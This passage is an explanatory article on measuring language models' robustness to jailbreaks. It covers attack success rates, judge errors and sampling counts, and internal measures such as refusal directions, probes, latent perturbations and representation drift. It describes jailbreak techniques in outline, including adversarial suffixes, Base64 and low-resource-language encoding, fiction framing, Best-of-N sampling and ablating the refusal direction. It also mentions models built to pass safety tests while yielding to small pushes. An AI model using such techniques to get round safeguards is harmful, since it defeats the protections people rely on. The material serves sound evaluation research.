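# Measuring the adversarial robustness of language models from their internal representations

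## What is measured when a language model is attacked?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Developers train most chat models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses its input to make it fail. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from general robustness, which concerns natural and unintended variation such as noise in real-world text.

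Researchers use the word "robustness" for two different things. The first is stability of answers, meaning that the model still answers correctly after an attacker alters the input in a way that should make no difference. For example, a model that labels a film review as positive should still do so after an attacker swaps a few words for synonyms. The second is continued refusal, meaning that the model keeps declining a harmful request however the attacker disguises it. In *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) include both in their working definition and say that the lack of standard definitions makes studies harder to compare.

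The way to tell whether an attack worked also differs. A film review has a correct label, and the attack has worked if the model's label is now wrong. With a harmful request, the attacker may put the request into cipher or rewrite it as a scene from a novel. There is no correct label to check the reply against, so someone has to read it to find out whether the attack worked.

To measure either kind of robustness, researchers can examine the model's output text or the numbers the model computes while producing it. The easiest way to see what these numbers are is to follow one request through a model.

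### From a request to a refusal

Suppose a user asks a model, "What reagent is used for process X?", where X yields something dangerous. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and adds a few special tokens that mark whose turn it is to speak. Each token becomes a list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's vector using that vector and those of the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation.

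Gemma 2 2B, one of three small models studied in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026), has 26 layers and hidden states of 2,304 numbers each. A 50-token prompt therefore produces 1,300 hidden states, or about three million numbers, and the user sees none of them.

In symbols, write $x$ for the prompt, $F_0$ for the step that turns tokens into vectors and $F_1, \ldots, F_L$ for the layers. Then

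$$h_0 = F_0(x), \qquad h_\ell = F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad z = W_U(h_L), \qquad p(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}.$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. The output step $W_U$ turns the last hidden state into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The final formula, the softmax, converts these scores into probabilities. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

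Many studies examine the hidden state at the last token of the prompt because the model computes the first token of its reply from it. If that first token is "I", the reply will quite likely continue "cannot help with that". Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, used such a token as a stand-in for refusal and traced its probability through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight chat model. They used a tuned lens, a small linear map for each layer, which they trained to approximate the final next-token probabilities from that layer's hidden state, before the later layers have run.

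Epifantsev and colleagues asked a model questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When the questions were open-ended, the probability of the refusal token rose gradually from about layer 11, and it rose further for questions the model refused in most of ten runs than for questions it never refused. They then asked the same questions as multiple choice, with four options and an instruction to answer with a letter. This is the benchmark's normal format and was not designed as an attack, but the model almost never refused. The probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, while the probability of the refusal token stayed near zero throughout.

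Each kind of measurement belongs to a stage on this path. Researchers can compare, classify or change the hidden-state vectors. From the next-token probabilities, they can calculate how likely the model is to produce a given reply without having to generate it. In *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, Gu, Huang and colleagues use the negative logarithm of such a probability as a signal while they disturb the hidden states. The stability measure in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses next-token probabilities, adding up how far the model's distributions diverge at each step of generation. Most published robustness figures come from the finished text, at the end of the path.

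### Scoring the finished text

Where a right answer exists, scoring is simple. Let $D$ be a test set of inputs $x$ with right answers $y$, let $x'$ be the attacked version of $x$, and let $f$ be the model. Clean accuracy is the share of items with $f(x) = y$. Accuracy under attack is the share that the model gets right after the attack:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{attack}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y].$$

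The attack success rate (ASR) looks only at the subset $D'$ of items that the model got right to begin with, and gives the share of those that the attack turns into errors:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D'} \mathbf{1}[f(x') \neq y].$$

If an attack targets only the inputs a model already classifies correctly, the ASR equals one minus the ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with near-synonyms, cut BERT's accuracy from 92.09% to 6.32%, which gives an ASR of $1 - 6.32/92.09 = 93.14\%$. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that the same attack cut a BERT model's accuracy from 48% to 3% on 100 test items, an ASR of 93.75%. The two rates are almost equal although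 the models' clean accuracies were very different, so an ASR of this kind should be reported with the clean accuracy.

The ASR also depends on what counts as one attack. An attacker usually tries several variants of each input, so *DecisionRobust* (2026) uses two versions of the ASR. The sample-level rate counts an input as broken if any variant works, while the candidate-level rate counts every variant separately. If an attacker tries five variants of each of ten inputs and exactly one variant per input works, the sample-level ASR is 100% and the candidate-level ASR is 20%.

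For continued refusal, the attack is a jailbreak: a prompt written or optimised to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a jailbreak attack as a transformation $\tau$ that takes a plain harmful prompt $P$ and returns a new prompt $\tau(P)$. It may add a suffix that tells the model to begin with "Sure, here's", or encode the request in Base64, a scheme for writing data as plain characters. The model $M$ replies, and a judge $J$ returns 1 if the reply counts as a success for the attacker and 0 if it does not. Over $n$ prompts,

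$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(M(\tau(P_i));\, P_i\big).$$

The judge compares the reply with the original request $P_i$ because a model may answer the disguised prompt fluently without giving the attacker anything useful.

A judge can be a person, a rule that searches for stock phrases such as "I cannot", or another language model. Classification needs no judge, which *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives as the reason robustness can be measured directly in most other domains. For open-ended replies, researchers must also choose what counts as a successful attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, found that some studies count any reply without an explicit refusal, some require a substantive attempt to respond, and others require the reply to fulfil the harmful purpose. In their own benchmark, a group of language models scores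 each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and again on whether it gives real help with the act. For most categories of harm, a reply that scores 2 on either scale counts as a violation.

Maple and colleagues also tested the models on the plain form of every request. Across eight open-weight models, 11.08% of replies to the plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% of replies to the jailbreak versions. Without the plain requests, a reader would attribute the full 18.65% to the jailbreaks. An ASR therefore depends on the model, the attacks, the prompts and the judge, which limits what it can show about the model alone.

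### Reading and altering hidden states

Hidden states are vectors, so the basic tools for studying them come from school geometry. Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way, regardless of their length:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they have the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For example, a hidden state with two numbers, $h = (3, 4)$, has length 5, so its cosine with the direction $\hat r = (1, 0)$ is 3/5, or 0.6.

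The simplest use of such geometry is to compare a model's hidden states on an original input, $h(x)$, and on its altered version, $h(x')$. The distance between them is called representation drift. Some researchers compute it as the length of the difference $h(x) - h(x')$, others as one minus the cosine similarity.

A second use is to look for a direction that stands for something. To find the refusal direction, a researcher collects hidden states at one layer for a set of harmful prompts and for a set of harmless prompts, averages each set, and subtracts:

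$$r = \operatorname{mean}\big(h \text{ on harmful prompts}\big) - \operatorname{mean}\big(h \text{ on harmless prompts}\big).$$

Features that the two sets share, such as being questions in English, largely cancel out. Epifantsev and colleagues used a close variant, with prompts that the model had refused and prompts that it had not. At layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B, harmless prompts had a cosine of about 0.03 with this direction, and a reference set of harmful prompts had a cosine of about 0.34. The hazardous questions that the model mostly refused had cosines of 0.11 to 0.12 in open form, but below 0.04 as multiple choice, close to the harmless prompts. The pattern was much weaker and noisier in a second model, Qwen3-8B, and Epifantsev and colleagues treat that result as only suggestive.

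A correlation of this sort leaves open whether the direction has any effect on the reply. To test that, a researcher changes the hidden state while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, and ablation removes the hidden state's component along it. With $\hat r$ for the direction scaled to length 1,

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat r \quad \text{(steering)}, \qquad h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r \quad \text{(ablation)}.$$

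In the two-number example, steering with $\alpha = 2$ turns $(3, 4)$ into $(5, 4)$, and ablation turns it into $(0, 4)$.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each they found one direction whose removal made the model stop refusing harmful requests and whose addition made it refuse harmless ones. They scored the replies both by searching for refusal phrases and by having a safety classifier judge the content, since a reply can contain no stock refusal phrase and still be harmless. Most later work on refusal starts from this result, but some of it has found more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of directions, with up to five dimensions, that all control refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in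 *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found clearly different directions for eleven kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them raised refusals in much the same way. Models may also represent harmfulness separately from refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes work in which a model's hidden states still marked a request as harmful after a jailbreak had suppressed the refusal.

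A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from hidden states. In its usual form, logistic regression, it computes

$$p(\text{harmful} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from labelled examples. The weight vector $w$ is itself a direction. Training chooses it to separate the examples as well as possible, whereas the refusal direction comes from simple averages. A probe can be cheap: Jiang and colleagues trained theirs on 64 pairs of replies, one refusing and one complying, and tested it on 200 other pairs.

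Steering is one case of a latent perturbation, which is any vector $\delta$ added to a hidden state while the model runs. An attacker need not know a good direction in advance, because an optimiser can search for one. Jiang and colleagues use an optimiser to search for the $\delta$ that makes the model most likely to open its reply with "Sure, here is". A large enough perturbation will disrupt any model, so they set a perturbation budget $\epsilon$ and require $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$. In one of their tests, the budget was 6% of the average length of a hidden state at that layer. They also add random vectors within the same limit as a matched random control, to show whether the direction of the perturbation matters or only its size.

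All of these tools require white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and hidden states as well as its outputs. Anyone has this access to an open-weight model, but an outside evaluator has to negotiate it with the developer of a closed one.

### Observation and intervention

Jiang and colleagues (June 2026) classify safety evaluations by whether they examine outputs or hidden states, and by whether they observe the model or intervene on it. These distinctions are independent, so an evaluation can observe hidden states without attacking the model, or attack the model and examine only its outputs. Together they give four cells, shown here with one example in each.

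| | Observation | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs** | ASR on a fixed list of harmful requests | Search for a prompt suffix optimised against this particular model |
| **Hidden states** | A probe that reads hidden states during an ordinary run | A latent perturbation within a fixed budget |

A measurement in the lower left cell is a static diagnostic, which reads hidden states without changing anything. An intervention test alters hidden states or weights and measures how the output changes. Altering the weights usually means further training. Jiang and colleagues, for example, train a model on harmful replies and count the training steps until it complies with 80% of harmful requests.

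The upper row includes a fixed set of jailbreak templates. Jiang and colleagues count these as observation rather than active attack because every model receives the same prompts and nothing adapts to the model under test. The suffix search adapts to the model by trying token changes, keeping those that bring the model closer to an affirmative opening, and repeating this for up to 500 steps.

The tests in the lower right cell push on a model's hidden states, but they are not purely internal, because they usually also need a judge to decide whether the resulting text is harmful. They show how close a refusing model is to complying, and refusing models can differ greatly in this. Jiang and colleagues built models that passed their observational tests about as well as the safe originals but gave way to a small push.

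## Why is the attack success rate not enough?

Researchers criticise the attack success rate on three grounds. Published rates often measure different quantities, so comparisons between them can be uninformative. The judges that decide what counts as a success make mistakes. Evaluators can also try only some of the possible attacks, so a low rate may only mean that they missed the ones that work. Good evidence supports each criticism, but evaluators can largely correct for unequal comparisons and judge errors from outputs alone. Untried attacks are harder to account for and are the main reason to look at hidden states.

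### Rates that measure different quantities

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as a clinical trial's survival rate estimates the rate for a wider group of patients. They set two conditions for comparing ASRs. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. For example, it would be unfair to compare a new treatment's two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate. The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR must accurately estimate its own probability. This requires suitable prompts and a judge that applies the intended criterion.

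Comparisons often fail the coherence condition because attacks get different numbers of tries. Suppose that a model complies with a certain harmful request 1% of the time, and that each try is independent. The chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^K,$$

which is about 10% for 10 tries, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392. A one-shot rate of 1% and a best-of-100 rate of 63% can therefore describe the same model under the same attack.

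The figure of 392 comes from a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. A well-cited study of Llama 2 13B Chat reported an ASR of 0.89 for "generation exploitation", which keeps the prompt unchanged and varies the settings for picking tokens, and 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a prompt suffix. But generation exploitation produced 392 replies to each prompt and kept the most promising one, while GCG produced only one reply per prompt.

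Chouldechova and colleagues then drew 49 replies per prompt at each setting from two Llama 2 models. The one-shot success rate stayed near 20% at almost every setting, but the best-of-49 rate rose with the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance to a small one. Over 49 tries, a small chance can become a likely success. In another test, they sent 160 requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% with about 50 tries, although with a different judge.

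The same 160 requests also show how prompts can undermine measurement validity. One is for tips on using adult dating apps, which is hardly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a compliant answer would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy for only one of the ten requests under "political activities".

The number of tries can reverse a ranking of attacks. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. Random changes to letters and capitalisation did worse than suffixes from a specially trained model on a single try, but better by 15 tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found a larger reversal on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. Placing the request inside a layered science-fiction story worked for 32% of requests with one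 reply each, while repeated rewriting worked for 64% with up to 25 replies. When both attacks had at most five replies, the story worked for 66% and rewriting for 16%. The five-reply limit also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole change.

Other ways of counting give different rates. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds, which measures how reliable an attack is. If each of five attempts has a 50% chance of success, the expected rate is 3% by this rule and 97% if one success is enough. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) divides successes by the total number of attempts. Fixed disguises succeeded in 0.04% of attempts on Fable 5 and 0.17% on Opus 4.8. An attacker may need only one harmful reply, and with roughly 50,000 attempts on each model, these rates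 amount to 17 and 80.

The scoring method can matter even more than the number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Hmong, and translated the replies back. The attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases when they scored replies by searching for refusal phrases, but in only 2.7% when a language model checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the replies from Vicuna and found that 31 merely repeated the request in English, without refusing or helping.

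The gap can be much smaller. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on models that use external software tools. The same six attacks had an average ASR of 76.7% when a program checked the logs for particular events, and 83.3% when a language model judged the whole record. Neither method is obviously wrong here, because a log check can miss a harmful outcome it was not written to detect.

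### Errors by the judge

When two judges disagree, researchers need human labels to find out which is right. Leo Schwinn and colleagues collected 6,642 human labels for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026). They attacked four open-weight models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The five attacks were repeated plain requests, two kinds of suffix search, rewriting by a second language model, and Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request. People rated replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful.

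People did not label a random sample of replies. An automated judge called StrongREJECT screened them first, and people labelled only those that it flagged as harmful. They rated 1,437 of these as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, so StrongREJECT was right about only 22% of the flagged replies. (The paper prints the percentages as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, which does not match its own counts.)

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled replies. Half of the replies were harmful, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Accuracy varied with the model under attack. On replies to plain requests, HarmBench's judge scored 45% for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed on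 the wrong verdict.

Schwinn and colleagues conclude that judges do only slightly better than a coin flip in adversarial evaluations. Their evidence supports this for replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, but not for all replies. The screening removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and StrongREJECT had already misclassified every harmless reply that remained. Suppose that a judge correctly classifies 900 plain refusals and 55 of 100 difficult replies. Its accuracy is 95.5% overall but 55% on the difficult ones. In a check of both flagged and unflagged replies in *ATTCK-R* (2026), a judge agreed with people in 246 of 279 cases, or 88%. That check used a different judge and different attacks, so it does not refute Schwinn and colleagues' finding, but it shows that judges' accuracy is not always close to chance.

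The low accuracy on flagged replies still matters, because those are the replies that an ASR counts as successes. To estimate the effect, Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also rated harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least successful. Best-of-N is especially prone to false alarms because it produces so many replies. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, 10,000 harmless replies will yield about ten false alarms, and one is enough to count the request as broken. However, the correction can only lower an ASR. Nobody labelled the unflagged replies, so the audit cannot show how many harmful ones StrongREJECT missed.

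Judge errors can also create a difference between two equally safe models. Let $\theta$ be the true success rate. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues show that, for one try per request, the expected ASR is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\theta + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\theta).$$

In their example, two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. If the judge has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second, the expected measured attack success rates are 46% and 60%.

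False alarms inflate the attack success rate most when real successes are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows this for the similar task of estimating how much online content breaks a platform's rules. If 1% of replies are harmful, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% will label about 6% of replies as harmful.

### What evaluators can repair with outputs alone

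The best defence of the ASR is that it measures whether an attacker gets harmful help, which is the outcome people care about. Unusual hidden states do no damage unless they lead to harmful behaviour, and a model that writes out harmful instructions is unsafe even if its hidden states look normal. Evaluators can also fix many of the ASR's flaws.

To make success rates comparable, researchers can give every attack the same number of tries, include plain requests as a baseline, and report how success grows with the number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues recommend all three, but note that the same number of replies can take different amounts of computation.

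Large numbers of tries are expensive, but Feng and colleagues found a way to predict their results from smaller ones. They assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities. From the results of $n$ tries per request, they estimate a number $a$ that describes how the chances are spread near zero. The predicted rate after $N$ tries is then

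$$\mathrm{ASR}_N \approx 1 - (1 - \mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}.$$

For example, if the ASR is 60% after 100 tries and $a$ is 0.3, the formula predicts 80% after 1,000 tries. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the predictions for 1,000 tries missed the measured rate by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method missed by 12.04 points. It assumed each request's true success rate equaled its observed rate, so it treated a request that had failed 100 times as impossible to break.

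Evaluators can correct for judge error by running the expected-ASR formula backwards:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}.$$

For the two equally safe models in the example, this gives $(0.46 - 0.16)/(0.76 - 0.16) = 0.5$ for the first and $(0.60 - 0.30)/(0.90 - 0.30) = 0.5$ for the second. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate the two error rates from a sample of human-labelled replies and how to calculate a confidence interval for the result. The sample must include unflagged replies. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and attack.

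The correction can still be wrong because people mislabel some replies, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how their errors carry over into the estimates of the judge's accuracy. The correction also becomes less reliable as the judge gets closer to guessing. With a TPR of 55% and an FPR of 45%, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of two percentage points in the measured ASR becomes an error of 20 points in the corrected one. In that case, people would have to label the replies instead of the judge.

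For attacks that produce many replies, another option is to collect several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. If a judge has precision $p$ and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of $K$ flagged replies is actually harmful is $1-(1-p)^K$. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) uses this formula to correct ASRs. With a precision of 22%, the chance of a real success rises from 22% with one flagged reply to 92% with ten. However, errors on the same request may well be correlated, which would lower the true chance.

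None of these fixes requires access to hidden states. Using hidden states would not eliminate judge error either, because researchers often rely on judges to train or check internal measurements.

### Attacks that nobody tried

Even a perfect judge and equal numbers of tries would leave the problem of coverage. Let $T$ be the set of attacks that an evaluator tried and $A$ the set of all attacks open to an attacker. Then

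$$\max_{\tau \in T} P(\text{success of } \tau) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in A} P(\text{success of } \tau).$$

The success rate of the best attack tried is only a lower bound on the worst case. One real success proves that a model can fail, but a different attack might still work even after many others have failed.

Researchers described this problem before chatbots became common. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue et al., 2018) argued that researchers use known attacks as a practical substitute for the worst case, so a defence may get better at resisting those attacks without becoming safer. When Uesato and colleagues attacked several recent defences with a different kind of search, the defended models' accuracy fell to nearly zero. A year later, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) reported that other researchers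 had quickly shown most papers proposing defences to be incorrect. The same problem has continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 defences, most of which had reported ASRs near zero, and achieved ASRs above 90% against most of them.

Judge error cannot explain all such reversals. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that score texts, such as those that rank search results. Most of its attacks succeed when an irrelevant or rejected text outscores a better one, so no judge is needed. The paper still found that models could look misleadingly robust when the attacker had less computation available.

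Trying more attacks raises the lower bound. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the best version of an attack fails on some prompts where other versions succeed, and recommends reporting results across all versions. But *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) points out that nobody can search every possible input. For example, an evaluator working from a list of known jailbreaks could easily have missed the multiple-choice format that suppressed refusals in Llama-3.1-8B.

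A refusal also doesn't show how close the model was to complying. Suppose the software always picks the most likely token. One model gives 51% probability to a token that begins a refusal and 49% to one that begins a compliant answer. Another gives the refusal token 99.9%. Both models refuse, so both count as zero in the ASR, but a small change to the prompt might make the first model comply.

Repeated sampling reveals some of this difference. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that nearly one prompt in five received both the lowest and the highest possible harmfulness score across ten replies. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. With one try per request, none succeeded under any of their three scoring methods. After 100 tries per request, half had succeeded according to their language-model judge, and about 42% according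 to an informal reading by one of the researchers. Sampling can still miss rare successes, since a request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 37% chance of failing all 100 times.

Next-token probabilities offer a more direct measure. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses them to estimate how likely a harmful continuation is after a given prompt, even if the model refused when tested. An evaluator can therefore estimate how close the model is to complying with a known prompt without reading hidden states. Prompts that the evaluator does not have are a harder problem. The same paper measures a model's susceptibility by the most dangerous prompt that an attacker has found so far, which is again a lower bound.

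Coverage is therefore the real argument for internal measurement. Any disguise an attacker gives a request can affect the reply only by changing the model's hidden states. An evaluator who changes those states directly may find a weakness without first finding a prompt that exploits it, which is part of the case for tampering with a model during evaluation. This argument supports intervention tests more than static diagnostics, which read hidden states only for the prompts that someone supplies. Intervention tests can still miss weaknesses, as a search over prompts can, and they can also produce hidden states that no prompt would cause.

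## How far do hidden states move when the answer stays the same?

A model can give the same answer to a question and a reworded version of it even when its hidden states for the two are quite different. Some researchers measure this representation drift to find weaknesses that don't show up in the answers. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) call a model robust if its hidden states stay stable, but merely fortuitous if they drift and the answer stays the same anyway. Measuring drift is a static diagnostic that needs only an ordinary run on each input.

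### Distance between two hidden states

Drift is the distance between the hidden state on the original input, $h$, and the hidden state on the altered input, $h'$, at the same layer and token. Researchers usually report it as the Euclidean distance, $\|h - h'\|$, or the cosine distance, $1 - \cos(h, h')$. Euclidean distance is hard to compare between models because it depends on the typical norm of a model's hidden states. Cosine distance avoids this problem.

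A toy case shows what both measures leave out. Suppose a model's last hidden state has two numbers, and the model answers "yes" if the second is positive and "no" if it is negative. The original input gives (10, 1), so the model answers "yes". Three altered inputs give the following results.

| New hidden state | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 9.0 | 0.77 | yes |
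| (10, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.996 | yes |
| (10, −0.5) | 1.5 | 0.99 | no |

The move to (1, 1) is by far the largest, but it doesn't change the answer. It doesn't make the model more fragile either, because the second number is still 1 and would have to fall just as far as before to change the answer. The move to (10, 0.1) nearly changes the answer, yet it is the smallest of the three by both measures.

In general, let $m$ be the model's margin, meaning how far its score is from the point where the answer changes. Let $g$ be the direction in the hidden state that raises this score fastest. If the score depends on the hidden state in a straight-line way, the answer flips when

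$$m + g \cdot (h' - h) < 0.$$

In the toy case, $m = 1$ and $g = (0, 1)$. The move to (1, 1) leaves the margin unchanged, and the move to (10, −0.5) reduces it by 1.5. Drift measures the size of $h' - h$ without using $m$ or $g$.

A model's hidden states should change when its input changes, so drift alone is not a fault. If someone translates a question into French, the right answer stays the same, but the model needs different hidden states to reply in French. A drift figure therefore needs a baseline, such as the usual distance between the hidden states of unrelated inputs, or the drift caused by a random change of the same size.

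### Comparing whole sets of hidden states

Researchers often want one figure for a whole layer. A popular choice is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced as a way to compare neural networks. Let $X$ be a table of hidden states for the original text, with one row per token and one column per dimension, and let $Y$ be the same table for the altered text. After subtracting each column's average,

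$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains it as the cosine of the angle between two other tables, which list how similar each item is to every other item within $X$ and within $Y$.

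CKA thus compares how the hidden states are arranged relative to one another, and it can miss a movement they all share. Rotating them all together leaves CKA at 1. Adding the same vector to each one also leaves it at 1, because subtracting the averages removes that vector. If an attack moved every hidden state equally far along the refusal direction, CKA would not detect the shift.

Intrinsic dimension describes the shape of a set of points. Points along a curve have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even if the curve winds through a space of 768 dimensions. The TwoNN method estimates it from each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, $r_1$ and $r_2$. For $N$ points,

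$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln\!\left(r_2^{(i)} / r_1^{(i)}\right)}.$$

If each point's second-nearest neighbour is 10% further away than its nearest, the estimated intrinsic dimension is about 10.5. Researchers compare the estimates for the original and altered text. A change in intrinsic dimension means that the cloud of points has a different local structure, but the whole cloud can move without changing its intrinsic dimension.

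### When a few dimensions or points dominate

In real models, a few dimensions can determine the result of a drift measurement, as the first number does in the toy case. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied four language models, each with hidden states of 768 numbers. In two late layers of one of them, XLNet, a single dimension accounted for more than 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. In BERT's eleventh layer, removing one dimension changed the similarities so much that the new values explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones.

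Timkey and van Schijndel also set each dimension to zero in turn and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. The dimensions that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the model's behaviour. They recommend standardising each dimension by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. This stops a few large dimensions from dominating the similarity score, but it doesn't identify which dimensions the output depends on.

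CKA has a similar weakness because its formula squares the contribution of each direction of variation, as *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) explains. Suppose the two numbers in the toy case are uncorrelated over many inputs, and the first has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1. Setting the second number to zero destroys the information that decides every answer, but CKA stays above 0.9999. Setting the first to zero changes no answers, but CKA falls to 0.01.

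Experiments show both effects. *Geometric Stability* (2026) removed only the largest principal component, the direction in which the points vary most, from an artificial dataset, and CKA fell from 1 to 0.273. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) removed components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. They had to remove 97% of them before the resulting CKA distance exceeded the distance between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. By then, the accuracy of a sentiment probe had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

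Ding and colleagues propose that a good measure should respond to all changes that affect what a model can do, and only those. By this standard, an older measure called orthogonal Procrustes distance did better than CKA. It rotates one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains. But it crossed its threshold only after about 85% of the components had been removed and the probe's accuracy had fallen to 70%.

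A single unusual token can also distort CKA. If 100 hidden states are single numbers, half of them −1 and half 1, moving one from 1 to 101 lowers CKA from 1 to 0.04, although the other 99 have not moved. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They also show that the movement can be in a direction that the next layer ignores, so it has no effect on the output.

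### Typos, random words and adversarial edits

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used CKA, intrinsic dimension and two output measures. They altered 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways: random characters, keyboard typos, random tokens, random words, synonyms, and shuffled tokens within one stretch of text. They then ran four GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models on the altered passages. The findings may not carry over to current chat models, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the larger Qwen model has only 1.5 billion parameters.

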